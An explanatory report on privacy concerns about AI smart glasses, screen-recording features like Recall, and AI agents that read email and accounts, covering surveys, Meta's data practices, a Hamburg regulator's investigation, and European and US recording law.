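In 2015 Daniel Castro and Alan McQuinn argued that public fear of a new technology follows a predictable course, which they called the privacy panic cycle. Both worked at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. In their account, few people worry at first. Then campaigners warn of dangers, and journalists and politicians repeat the warnings until fear peaks. The fear subsides as people use the technology and find that the worst predictions did not come true, and eventually most people stop thinking about it. Castro and McQuinn concluded that governments should not make rules at the height of the panic.

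The Kodak camera is the classic example of objections fading. It went on sale in 1888 and let amateurs take pictures almost anywhere. Newspapers complained about "Kodak fiends" who photographed strangers. In 1890 the Boston lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis listed "instantaneous photographs" among the threats that justified a legal right to privacy. A generation later, snapshots were an ordinary part of a holiday. Camera phones caused similar alarm in the early 2000s, when some gyms and schools banned them, but hardly anyone now objects to a phone because it has a camera.

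Castro and McQuinn are right about how these stories ended, but new rules were part of the reason. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertisements without asking her. The next year, after a public outcry, the state banned using people's pictures in advertising without their consent. In 2004 Congress made it a crime to secretly take intimate pictures of people on federal property. Phones sold in Japan and South Korea came with a shutter sound that owners could not turn off, which is close to the idea Meta rejected as impractical for its glasses. Gyms still commonly forbid photography in changing rooms.

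The theory is also hard to test, because anyone who sees strong objections can say that the panic has not yet peaked. The Kodak and the camera phone both succeeded, so their histories were bound to show objections fading. Glass disappeared before most people had encountered it, so it cannot show whether they would have got used to it. The theory does imply that the worst predictions will fail once a technology is common, but one of them has so far come true for camera glasses, as the pickup videos on Instagram show.

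### Complying without approving

Nora Draper and Joseph Turow, who study media and marketing, argue that using a technology doesn't mean people have stopped objecting to it. In a 2019 paper they described "digital resignation", the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. They argued that companies encourage this feeling, partly through vague or misleading language, such as calling a document a privacy policy when it mostly sets out how the company will use people's data.

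Draper and Turow had earlier helped measure resignation in a 2015 survey of 1,506 American adults. People counted as resigned if they agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little of it. By this measure, 58% were resigned. People who knew more about how marketers use data were more likely to be resigned, the opposite of what we would expect if better information calmed their fears.

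The smart speaker owner who said a little more data would not matter fits this description, as do the commenters who thought companies already had everything the Looki camera could take. But not every user is resigned. Some of Malkin's participants listened to their own recordings and did not mind them.

Giving people an easy way to refuse can help distinguish resignation from approval. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission, with a single on-screen question, before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. By most estimates, a majority refused, though many of them had presumably used the same apps for years without complaint. Far fewer people use controls they have to look for, such as the page for deleting old Alexa recordings, so low use of such controls is weak evidence that people are content.

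In a 2019 paper on YouTube comments about Glass, the philosophers of technology Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek suggest that a device can also change what people mean by privacy. The commenters worked out what privacy required as they argued about Glass, for example what people could reasonably expect in public, rather than judging Glass against a fixed idea of privacy. If Kudina and Verbeek are right, objections may fade because people's standard of privacy has changed, which would not show that the original worry was mistaken or that people had given up.

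This makes polls from different years hard to compare, because people who answer "yes" in each may be worried about different things. Concerns about Glass in 2014 included hackers accessing private data. In 2026, CNIL reported that French concerns included consent, what happens to the data and the use of AI to make deepfakes, a word that did not exist in 2014.

### Polls from 2014 and 2026

The polls in the table asked such different questions that they can't show whether worry about smart glasses changed between 2014 and 2026, even though their results look similar.

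| Poll | Who answered | What they agreed with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2014 | 1,001 American adults | It would be a change for the worse if most people wore implants or other devices that constantly showed them information | 53% |
| Toluna, 2014 | Americans | Privacy concerns would keep them from wearing Glass | 72% |
| CNIL, January 2026 | 2,128 French adults | Smart glasses pose a risk to privacy | 67% |
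| Security.org, July 2026 | 1,096 American adults | They were at least somewhat worried about being secretly recorded in public | 72% |
| Security.org, July 2026 | Americans unlikely to buy smart glasses | Privacy concerns contributed to their decision | 56% |

The two 72% figures match only by coincidence. Toluna, a market research firm, asked why people would not wear Glass, while Security.org asked about other people recording them. Pew's question did not mention a camera, and the word "implants" probably put some people off.

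The 2013 poll is even less useful. The claim that 90% of Americans would not wear Glass because it was socially awkward seems to come from a YouGov poll of smartphone owners, in which only 10% said they would wear it regularly. Some of the other 90% may have had other reasons.

The French question was broader than any of these. People can agree that smart glasses pose a risk to privacy without being personally worried or wanting to ban them, since phones and bank cards pose risks too. CNIL's English account uses the word "risk", while the Polish leaflet that repeated the result uses the stronger word "threat". CNIL also found distrust, unease, worry and annoyance, so many respondents did feel something stronger, but its account gives no percentages for these.

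The most comparable questions are the two that asked why people would not wear or buy the glasses. Security.org gives two figures for the share of non-owners who are unlikely to buy, 45% and 59%. If 56% of them cited privacy, that is between a quarter and a third of all non-owners, less than half of Toluna's 72%. The difference might mean that objections have faded, but Security.org asked only people who were unlikely to buy, so its figure leaves out anyone who was undecided because of privacy. Privacy is also an ambiguous reason, since people could be worried about their own data or about what strangers would think.

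Only surveys that repeat the same questions can show whether objections fade. For smart speakers, the one example is the American survey in which concern and ownership both rose between 2019 and 2020. Security.org calls its survey the first wave and plans to compare later results with it.

For now, the July figures suggest that people are uneasy but that few have changed their behaviour. Only 8% of American adults said smart glasses had changed how they behave in public, though 15% of those aged 18 to 29 did. But 60% did not trust the manufacturers to handle video and data properly, and 85% favoured a law requiring a visible sign when the glasses record. Support for that law suggests that many people still mind being recorded.

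Resignation fits these answers better than fading alarm does, but there is a simpler explanation for the 8%. People cannot easily avoid something they do not notice, and only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses in public. *An Exploration of User and Bystander Attitudes About Mobile Live-Streaming Video* (2019) made a related criticism, that proposals for protecting bystanders generally assume everyone knows what wearable cameras look like and when they are on.

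### Why stated concern predicts purchases poorly

Worry about camera glasses and sales of them can rise together partly because the worry and the sales come from different people. A company does not need the approval of people who would never have bought a pair. If the 72% of American adults who worry about secret recording all refused to buy, about 75 million others would remain, roughly ten times the number of pairs that Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold worldwide in 2025. A smart speaker can record its owner, whereas camera glasses benefit the buyer and record other people.

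People can also tell a pollster that privacy matters without giving anything up, but when they buy something they may have to weigh privacy against other things they want. In a German experiment published in 2012, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy DVDs from two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal details. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost everybody bought there. When prices were the same, buyers still did not favour the shop that asked for less.

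Buyers do sometimes care about privacy, however. In a 2011 experiment by Janice Tsai and colleagues, people paid slightly more to buy from shops with better privacy ratings when those ratings appeared next to the shops in search results. The ratings made the difference in privacy easy to see when people were choosing. Somebody trying on Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in a shop sees the price and the frame, but would have to read several documents to learn which photos the company keeps.

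Privacy does seem to stop some sales. Among people who told Security.org they were unlikely to buy the glasses, 56% gave privacy as a reason, compared with 67% for price and 43% for having no use for them. Privacy also put off about half of the people in Lau's study who had decided against a smart speaker. But people could tick several reasons in the Security.org survey, and someone who found the glasses too expensive might tick privacy too. We can't tell from the survey how many of the 56% would have bought a pair if privacy had been their only doubt.

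Stated enthusiasm is no better a guide. Security.org calculated that as many as 64 million Americans could buy smart glasses over the next year, by counting everyone who was at least slightly likely to. IDC forecast that companies would ship 13.6 million pairs without a display worldwide in 2026.

Privacy concerns may affect how people use smart glasses more than whether they buy them, so sales figures can miss their effect. In the July survey, 36% of owners had disabled a feature for privacy reasons. Most owners had not bought their glasses to record all day. Only 19% had considered always-on video or AI memory important when choosing them, compared with 52% for hands-free video. Among non-owners, only 17% found the always-on features appealing.

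## How much of what devices record reaches AI companies?

Companies that sell AI glasses probably never receive most of the photos and videos taken with them, but they do receive nearly everything wearers ask the assistant. No company publishes how many recordings it receives. The evidence consists of the companies' terms, one regulator's study of Meta's glasses, and accounts from people whose job was to look at the footage.

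### What Meta receives

EFF notes that the Meta AI app automatically imports gallery pictures from the glasses by default, but only to the owner's phone. Meta says it does not train on these pictures, and Laptop Mag's *The best smart glasses you can buy just got a lot creepier* reports that this includes pictures the wearer took by saying "Hey Meta, take a photo".

Asking "Hey Meta, what is this?" sends Meta a picture that it can keep and train on, while a picture taken with the photo command stays private. The two commands sound much alike, so a wearer could easily not know the difference. Either way, Meta gets a recording of the wearer saying the command.

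Meta changed its terms in an April 2025 email to owners, quoted by MacRumors (2025). The assistant can now use the camera unless the owner turns off "Hey Meta" altogether. MacRumors understood the terms to also allow training on pictures uploaded through the optional cloud media setting, but Meta told Engadget that it does not train on these.

According to its *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps voice recordings and transcripts for up to a year unless the owner deletes them sooner. An owner who spoke to the assistant ten times a day and never deleted anything could have about 3,650 recordings on Meta's servers after a year. The recordings include background sound, so they may also capture a friend talking next to the wearer.

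Meta changes the pitch of recordings before reviewers hear them, which disguises the voice but not names or addresses spoken aloud. The Indian version of the notice adds that the reviewers include Meta employees and outside vendors. Both versions cover only voice and set no time limit for the pictures that the assistant analyses.

Besides training on conversations with its assistant, Meta planned to use them to personalise advertisements from December 2025, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site about the advertising industry. PPC Land also reports that training on Europeans' conversations began on 27 May 2025, a year earlier than the date in Sunglass Hut's answers for its staff.

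### What Hamburg's investigators found

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, the German authority responsible for Meta's services, published a report on the glasses on 10 September 2026. Its investigators mainly examined the first-generation Ray-Ban Meta Wayfarer, released in 2023. They took the frame apart, monitored the traffic between the Meta AI app and Meta's servers, inspected the files the app stored on a phone, and requested the data Meta held on their test account.

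The study could not independently establish which pictures reach Meta. PPC Land reports that the investigators could not read the memory chip and that encryption hid most of the app's traffic. They could decrypt only one channel, which sent diagnostic data, such as the phone's model and a permanent identifier, each time the app synced. The claim that gallery pictures stay on the phone therefore still rests on Meta's word.

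The app's own files were more informative and included a log of the time of every voice command and the text that the assistant read back. The wake word worked almost only when the wearer said it, and false activations were rare, though "metamorphosis" could cause one. Smart speakers in the 2020 tests did worse, since television dialogue could trigger them, but PPC Land gives no hourly rate of false activations for a proper comparison.

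The investigators also found database tables with names such as "face" and "face_group". The tables were empty, and in tests the investigators found no sign that the glasses were identifying anyone. But PPC Land reports that in June EFF and Wired found that somebody could manually trigger software to recognise people the glasses had seen before, and that Meta then changed the software to prevent this. The two findings are compatible if the teams tested different versions. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Datenschutzbehörde sieht bei Meta Smart Glasses Risiko für heimliche Aufnahmen* that the authority concluded that the basic structures for activating facial recognition later were already in place.

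Deleting data was harder than it looked. Until an update in spring 2026, owners could not delete all their conversations with the assistant at once. Even after the update, deleting the conversations left the owner's questions in a separate voice log under another menu. Withdrawing consent to voice storage stopped new recordings from being stored, but the old ones remained until the owner deleted them too.

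On the first-generation glasses, the recording light flashes brightly for a photo but only glows dimly when the assistant uses the camera. On the second generation, it does not come on at all for the assistant. Bystanders therefore get less warning of pictures that go to Meta, where contractors may see them, than of photos that normally stay on the wearer's phone.

The investigators judged the light almost invisible outdoors or in direct sunshine. Nicolaus points out that the report does not give the distances and angles at which they tested it, which makes this finding hard to check. The difference between taking a photo and using the assistant is easier to verify, because anyone with the glasses can try both.

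### The contractors in Kenya

On 27 February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation into the people who review footage from the glasses, according to *Meta Ray-Ban* (Milan, 2026). The newspaper had spoken to workers in Nairobi, Kenya, who labelled pictures and videos for Sama, a company that Meta had hired. Labelling means marking what a picture shows, for example by drawing a box around a lamp, so that a model can learn to recognise lamps.

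The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. In one clip, a man left his glasses on a bedside table, and his wife came in and changed her clothes. Software was supposed to blur faces before the workers saw them, but they said it sometimes failed.

These accounts cannot show how common such footage was, since workers remember shocking clips better than ordinary ones. They do show that Meta's filters let intimate footage through. The clip of the wife is also hard to reconcile with the idea that owners choose what they share with the assistant. The woman had not chosen to share anything, and the man had presumably left a session running or started one without noticing.

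*Meta sued over AI smart glasses' privacy concerns* (ai-news-security.pages.dev) reports that Meta replied that it uses the footage to improve features such as object recognition and has strict security and confidentiality requirements for contractors. It also reports that Meta faces a lawsuit, and contrasts the reviews with advertising that promised owners control over what they captured. The page is a weak source because it credits the investigation to the Norwegian Consumer Council instead of the Swedish newspaper.

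Members of the European Parliament also questioned Meta. CW Pakistan reports that they asked the European Commission to consider whether its planned changes to EU privacy law would weaken people's protection as AI spread to consumer devices.

### What Google promises

Google's new glasses, developed with Samsung and the eyewear companies Warby Parker and Gentle Monster, go on sale on 10 December 2026 from $395. Shahram Izadi, who leads the project, announced the glasses' privacy protections on 12 November in *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (2026). Engadget's *Google really needs you to know it cares about smart glasses privacy* (Low, 2026) called the announcement a bit attention-seeking but some of the policies "genuinely good".

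Google's glasses differ most from Meta's in how they handle questions to the assistant. When a wearer asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about a menu, the glasses should remove the faces of people nearby before Gemini processes the picture. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, adds that Google will not train AI on the picture, use it to target advertisements, or add it to the wearer's Gemini history. Meta's training on such pictures is therefore a business decision.

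Google's promises have gaps. The face removal does not apply to photos and videos wearers save for themselves, according to KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*. A picture without faces can still show a name badge or distinctive clothing, which the Hamburg authority treats as ways to identify somebody. The training promise covers what the camera captures, but neither account extends it to the wearer's spoken questions or Gemini's answers, which might describe the people in the picture.

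Pogorelec also notes that, for now, the accounts of face removal and of detecting covered recording lights describe what Google designed the glasses to do. Independent testers can check these features once the glasses are on sale.

Izadi told CNN that Google has no plans to add facial recognition now or in the future. Google also bans from its app store any app that uses the glasses' camera to identify faces in real time. But Google can change these policies, as Meta changed its terms in 2025.

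Even Realities, a smaller company, sells glasses without a camera. They have separate switches for cloud backup, AI memory and sharing usage data, and the company says the core features still work with all three off.

The table sets out the three companies' terms. "Unclear" marks points that the statements described above do not settle.

| Recording | Sent by default? | Seen by people? | Kept for how long? | Used for training? |
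|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: photos and videos for the gallery | No | Not unless the owner shares them | On the phone until the owner deletes them, or 30 days on Meta's servers with cloud media | No, according to Meta |
| Meta: pictures for the assistant | Yes, when the wearer asks about something in view | Yes, some | Unclear | Yes, though owners in the EU can object |
| Meta: voice recordings | Yes, when the wearer uses the assistant | Yes, some, with the pitch changed | Up to a year, or up to 90 days after Meta detects a false activation | Yes, though owners in the EU can refuse storage |
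| Google: pictures for Gemini | Yes, to the phone or Google's servers, without bystanders' faces | Unclear | Unclear, but not in the Gemini history | No |
| Even Realities: conversations | Cloud features are optional | Unclear | Owners can delete cloud data | No |

### Why the glasses need servers

AI glasses send pictures to servers because they cannot run a large model themselves. Meta's glasses lack the computing power, according to nextpit. Adding more is difficult because of battery, heat and memory limits.

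The battery in the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses stores about 0.6 watt-hours, roughly a twenty-fifth as much as a phone's. A processor drawing one watt would empty it in about 36 minutes, even if the camera, speakers and radio used nothing. Nearly all of that energy would become heat next to the wearer's temple, and the wearer couldn't put the glasses down and keep using them, as they could with a hot phone.

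The memory a model needs depends on its number of parameters. At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 billion parameters needs 1.5 gigabytes, and one with a trillion needs 500 gigabytes. The glasses that Hamburg took apart had 32 gigabytes of storage in total. The smaller model would fit but would answer difficult questions less well, and the processor would have to process all its parameters for every word of the answer, which uses power.

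Sending one compressed picture takes relatively little energy, so a device that captures pictures only when triggered can easily leave the analysis to servers. Continuous capture is harder because streaming video all day keeps the device's radio running. This gives manufacturers a practical reason, apart from privacy, to analyse more on the device. The device could, for example, discard near-identical pictures of the same desk and send only the few that show something new.

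The Gadgeteer reports that Google passes heavy AI work to the wearer's phone or to Google's servers to keep the glasses light. The phone can run a model of a few billion parameters, and a picture it analyses need not reach a company at all.

### Would on-device processing solve the problem?

Some manufacturers think processing data on the device could solve much of the privacy problem. Gizmodo reports that makers of smart glasses reject the idea that all such products must repeat what happened to Google Glass, and Apple reportedly plans to sell its glasses partly on doing more processing on the device. Small models are improving, and phones can already transcribe speech, translate signs and detect wake words locally.

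The main objection to expecting processing to move onto devices is that models on servers are improving too, and companies build their most attractive features around them. Amazon gave this reason when it withdrew the setting that kept some Echo owners' voice recordings at home. Companies that want training data also have less reason to move processing off their servers.

Both sides may be right, depending on the request. A small model can easily translate a menu, but choosing a wine that the wearer's sister would like requires broad knowledge and information about her. If most requests are simple, on-device processing could keep most pictures away from the company. But the difficult requests would still go to its servers, and those are likely to reveal the most about the wearer's life.

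Another option is a server whose operator cannot see the data. Apple introduced such a system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It processes a request, returns the answer and deletes the data, and Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software. Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, but Pogorelec reports that it has not reached the glasses yet. If the glasses used such a system, recordings would leave the owner's devices, but the company would have nothing to keep or train on. The glasses could also use a large model, so this seems more promising than trying to run everything on the glasses themselves.

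None of this protects a bystander from the wearer. The men who posted videos of women on Instagram needed only an ordinary camera and an account. On-device processing could even increase recording by making all-day capture cheaper and easier to defend. A device could then film far more than today's glasses while sending the company less video, but if it sent a written summary of each day, the company might still learn most of what mattered.

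### European law and the household exemption

The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as a father's video for his daughter's grandmother, but European courts interpret this household exemption narrowly. In Ryneš (2014), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street.

The Hamburg authority argues that glasses often fall outside the exemption too. According to PPC Land, it compares a commuter whose glasses let them ask an AI assistant about strangers on a train to someone operating a body camera. The wearer needs a legal basis for recording the other passengers, and the authority examines two.

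People can consent to being recorded only if they know what they are agreeing to. In a 2025 case about body cameras in Swedish public transport, the Court of Justice required that people receive the essential facts when they are recorded. People cannot learn from a small light who is filming or why, so the wearer would have to speak to them or wear a sign.

The other legal basis is legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent if it is necessary for a genuine purpose and the other person's interests do not outweigh that purpose. The authority expects bystanders' interests to prevail in most everyday situations, because the glasses can record them without their noticing. Blind and partially sighted wearers may be an exception, since they need the glasses to get around and a cane or guide dog often makes them recognisable, but the authority wants each case assessed separately.

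*Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor erheblichen Risiken* (Reuter, 2026) quotes the data protection authority's conclusion that recording people outside one's close friends and family will rarely be lawful.

If the wearer has not opted out of AI training, the authority holds that the household exemption cannot apply, because Meta then uses the data for its own purposes. The wearer and Meta become joint controllers, sharing legal responsibility for the data, and each needs a legal basis, which the authority thinks neither can realistically have. The European Data Protection Board's October statement instead emphasised the company's duties.

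On Hamburg's reading, a father who asks the assistant about a tree shares responsibility if the picture includes a stranger on a bench and Meta may train on it. Training is on by default, so many owners may be breaking the law without knowing it. This is harsh on owners, who cannot see what Meta does with their pictures, and regulators are unlikely to pursue many of them. The argument is more useful against Meta, which chose the default.

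Meta's best precedent is a May 2025 ruling by a Cologne appeals court, which let it train AI on public posts by adult Facebook and Instagram users as a legitimate interest. The Hamburg authority replies that those users had accounts, had made their posts public themselves, and could have heard about the plan and objected. None of this is true of the stranger on the bench. The distinction is convincing, but Hamburg's report is a regulator's legal opinion that no court has tested. Ireland's regulator, not Hamburg's, leads EU privacy enforcement against Meta, because the company has its European headquarters there. The proposed changes to the GDPR would also strengthen the case for legitimate interest.

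German authorities disagree about how visible the light on Meta's glasses is. A separate German law bans recording devices disguised as everyday objects, and the Federal Network Agency used it in 2017 against a talking doll called Cayla. Reuter reports that the agency sees no grounds to ban the glasses because it considers their light clearly visible, which contradicts Hamburg's findings.

On 25 November the newspaper taz reported that Germany's federation of consumer organisations had sued the company behind Ray-Ban in a German court over the glasses and planned to sue Meta as well.

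### Consent to record a conversation in the United States

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so a wearer there can usually photograph strangers in public. For audio, federal law allows people to record a conversation they are part of, but about a dozen states, including California, Florida, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent.

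Laws that require consent to record conversations apply to some uses of AI glasses but not others. A photo of a menu doesn't record a conversation, but a video of a dinner that includes sound may. California's law protects only confidential conversations, not those that people could reasonably expect others to overhear or record. Anyone recorded there without the required consent can sue for $5,000 per violation. People who wear a pendant or wristband that listens all day are much more exposed to such claims than people whose glasses film for a few seconds, because the pendant or wristband owner would need consent from everyone they talked to in private.

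Whether a recording is legal can also depend on how openly the wearer makes it. Washington treats an announcement as consent if everyone in the conversation can hear it and the recording includes it. Massachusetts prohibits secret recording. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of a man who had filmed an arrest on Boston Common, because he had held his phone in plain view. Someone wearing ordinary-looking glasses with a faint light would find it harder to argue that they had recorded openly.

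Judges have used different tests to decide whether the AI company itself counts as an eavesdropper. In February 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit against Google to proceed on behalf of people whose customer-service calls its AI had processed. The judge reasoned that Google could be an outsider to the calls if it was capable of using them to improve its own models, whether or not it had done so. Other judges have asked whether a company actually used the recordings. If courts applied the capability test to glasses, Meta's terms would count against it, since they allow training on stored voice recordings. Google's promise not to train on pictures would be little help, because eavesdropping laws protect speech.

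## Can AI companies get personal context without ambient devices?

AI companies can get a great deal of personal context without placing cameras or microphones near people, because messages, appointments, purchases and work documents are already digital. More people set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in the six weeks after its launch than bought Meta's glasses in all of 2025. Most of what digital records leave out is physical, such as unrecorded conversations, what happens in a room, and how people do things with their hands.

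### What people type into a chatbot

A company can learn about people most easily when they tell its chatbot about themselves. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, found that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. That is a little under four a day each, about the number of recordings a typical smart speaker household made in Malkin's survey. But a message to ChatGPT can include a medical history or a draft letter of resignation, which is much more than a speaker may learn from a three-word request. Fewer than 2% of the messages were about relationships or personal reflection, though people also reveal a lot about themselves when they ask for help with a job application.

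Before companies added memory, a chatbot started each conversation with no information about the user. Memory software saves facts from earlier conversations, or searches those conversations, and adds whatever seems relevant to the text the model receives with the next question. Memory gives the model access to this information during use, not training. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (May 2026) reported that ChatGPT's default model also draws on the user's uploaded files and, if connected, Gmail.

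ChatGPT's memory is still unreliable, so it is safer to repeat important details such as a nut allergy. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own scores, which rose from 67.9% to 82.8% for factual recall between 2025 and 2026, and from 52.2% to 75.1% for long-term accuracy.

OpenAI can train on consumers' conversations unless they turn off a setting, and users can delete individual memories. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) describes a December 2025 change to Facebook's privacy policy under which the company collects people's conversations with Meta's AI, along with what others tell the AI about them. If a woman asks how to help her brother stop drinking, Meta may then hold information about him that he didn't provide.

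### Agents that read email and pay bills

An AI agent usually needs access to its user's accounts to carry out tasks. Meta's agent Muse, released in the United States on 8 September 2026, can send emails, book travel and buy things, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. SiliconANGLE notes that Muse needs far more information than Facebook or Instagram have access to, including email, calendars, finances, fitness data and smart home apps.

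In its launch announcement, Meta (2026) gives the example of Muse remembering friends' dietary restrictions before sending invitations to a dinner party. This is the same kind of information as the nut allergy that an assistant in glasses might need, and Muse can get it from something its user once mentioned in a chat.

Users choose which services to connect and whether Muse may only read their email or also send it. Each user's agent and data sit on a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, and Meta says it does not share them with its advertising systems. But Meta can use what people ask Muse unless they opt out, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta has promised to release a version this year that encrypts everything with a key only the user holds. If it works as described, Meta would store the data but could not read it or train on it.

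OpenAI launched its agents, called dots, in September for its more expensive plans. It opened them to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December, according to its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the Japanese launch announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026). In one of OpenAI's examples, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the dot needs a record of the user's purchases.

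ChatGPT can connect to many of the same sources. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that free users in the United States could link their bank accounts from 2 October, and that Apple iCloud users could link their mail and calendars from 27 October. Other users can connect health data or a credit report.

The health feature shows how quickly a default can change. In September, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of the people using the feature let ChatGPT consult their data without asking each time. New connections now allow this unless the user changes the settings. Those early users had made the effort to connect their health data, so they were probably more willing to allow this access than people who will get the setting automatically.

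### Recall, a lifelog of the screen

In May 2024 Microsoft, where Gordon Bell had built MyLifeBits, announced Recall, a similar feature for a new class of Windows computers called Copilot+ PCs. Recall would take a picture of the screen every few seconds, and software on the computer would read the text and analyse the images. Somebody who vaguely remembered a recipe or a chart could describe it and find when it had been on the screen. Microsoft said that the pictures would stay on the computer and that it would not train AI on them. It planned to turn Recall on by default.

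The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* recounts that security researchers examined Recall before its release and found its database unencrypted, so any program on the computer could copy it. One of them, Alexander Hagenah, published a tool that did so. A thief could find bank statements, passwords and private messages together in the database. Critics also worried about people whose abusive partners could get into their computers. Britain's privacy regulator asked Microsoft what safeguards it had.

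Microsoft changed course within three weeks. On 7 June it said that Recall would stay off unless the user turned it on, and six days later it removed Recall from the computers that were about to go on sale. In September it described a rebuilt version that encrypts the pictures and opens them only after the user confirms their identity, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. The new version is designed to filter out passwords and card numbers, and users can exclude particular apps and websites or remove Recall. Testers received it in November 2024, and Microsoft released it to owners of Copilot+ PCs on 25 April 2025.

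Objections continued after the release. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began blocking Windows from taking screenshots of its window, because Recall could save messages that the sender had set to disappear. In 2026, according to The BL:UF, Hagenah accessed the data in the rebuilt version too. Microsoft replied that Recall was working as designed.

Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers can run Recall, and Microsoft has not published how many owners have turned it on. *Windows 11* (2026), on the German finance site FinanzNachrichten, reported in November that Microsoft apparently plans to offer Recall more widely after further changes.

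Microsoft is also working on a more limited alternative. WinFuture's *Windows 11* (2026) describes it as Project Pantheon, a cloud service in which users would save items by hand and search them through a chat. It has no launch date. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* calls what seems to be the same feature Context Vault and quotes someone who had "literally never" wanted "a tool like Recall".

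Project Pantheon would replace continuous capture with triggered capture, which addresses the complaint that Recall records everything. But it would also send more data to Microsoft, because items that people save to a cloud service reach the company's servers and stay there, whereas Recall's pictures stop at the third step of the capture chain.

Chronicle, a feature of OpenAI's Codex app for Mac, regularly takes pictures of the screen and sends them to OpenAI's servers, which turn them into written notes, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Codex for Mac now watches your screen to build context*. Chronicle stores the notes unencrypted on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Chronicle* explains that the company does not normally keep the pictures or train on them. But when Codex uses the notes later, OpenAI may train on their contents if the user's settings allow it. Meta reportedly plans something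 similar for its super-sensing glasses.

Chronicle sends much more data to a company than Recall does. But its users had to turn it on and pay at least $100 a month, and OpenAI did not offer it in the EU, Britain or Switzerland at launch. Microsoft had planned to turn Recall on by default for ordinary people who bought a new computer.

### Meetings and office files

Conversations at work are becoming digital records too. In September, OpenAI released a test version of a meeting tool to some paying Mac users. It takes notes, lists what people agreed to do, and deletes the audio once the notes are ready. Otter, an older transcription service, said in 2025 that it had more than 25 million users, about ten times as many as Plaud reports.

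Employers decide what happens to many of these records, as police departments do with body camera footage. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* say administrators can manage ChatGPT's access to Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and Outlook, though it can open only what the employee using it is already allowed to see. Dots are on by default for Enterprise and Edu customers. OpenAI says it does not train on business customers' data unless they agree, so office records could give its assistants a lot of context while adding little to its training data.

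Meeting transcripts also include people who never signed up for the service. In August 2025 a Californian man sued Otter, alleging that its software had recorded him in a meeting without his consent, although he had no Otter account, and that the company used such recordings for training. Privacy International asks a similar question about agents in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*: what happens to the data of a person's family and employer when an agent reads that person's calendar and email?

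### Ten million accounts in six weeks

Muse has gained accounts about 12 times as fast as Meta's glasses sold in 2025, even though the Muse count covers only the United States and Canada. By 21 October more than 10 million people there had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta and EssilorLuxottica sold just over 7 million pairs of glasses worldwide in 2025.

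This comparison favors Muse because an account is free and takes minutes to set up, while the glasses cost at least $200. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told analysts a quarter of the people who set up Muse use it every day. That would be about 2.5 million people. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that a little over 4 million people used Muse each week a few weeks after the launch, and that 3 million of them gave it at least one instruction. Meta has not said how many owners wear their glasses every day, so nobody outside the company can compare actual use.

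An account also doesn't show how much context Meta gets. Zuckerberg said that the most common use was shopping, which may reveal little more than a shoe size and a delivery address. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that connecting email and calendars was also popular, but Meta gave no number for it.

Digital records can also cover the years before a person starts using an agent, which the number of accounts doesn't show. Glasses can't record anything from before somebody buys them, but an inbox may go back decades, as Bell's did. A person can give an agent that history in a few seconds by connecting the inbox, without having to charge or wear anything.

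### Does it matter that bystanders see no device?

These services may have spread rapidly because nobody nearby sees anything to object to. Somebody who writes to a friend about a divorce does not expect an AI company's agent to read the message, and probably never finds out that it did. In Nissenbaum's terms, the information has gone to a recipient the writer did not expect. The same happens when a stranger's glasses send a picture of a bystander to Meta, but the bystander may notice the glasses.

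Gmail's history supports this explanation. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, its software scanned messages, including those from people who had never agreed to Google's terms, to choose advertisements. Thirty-one privacy and civil liberties groups asked Google to suspend the service. But people writing to Gmail users had little occasion to complain to them. Gmail had passed a billion users by 2016, a year before Google said it would stop using the contents of emails for advertising.

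Recall shows that hiding a recording from bystanders does not remove the owner's objections. It had no camera and bystanders could not see it, yet it provoked enough hostility to delay its release by ten months. Most critics were defending the computer's owner, who had the most to lose if someone stole the screenshots. The main exception was Signal, which was protecting people whose messages might end up in someone else's archive.

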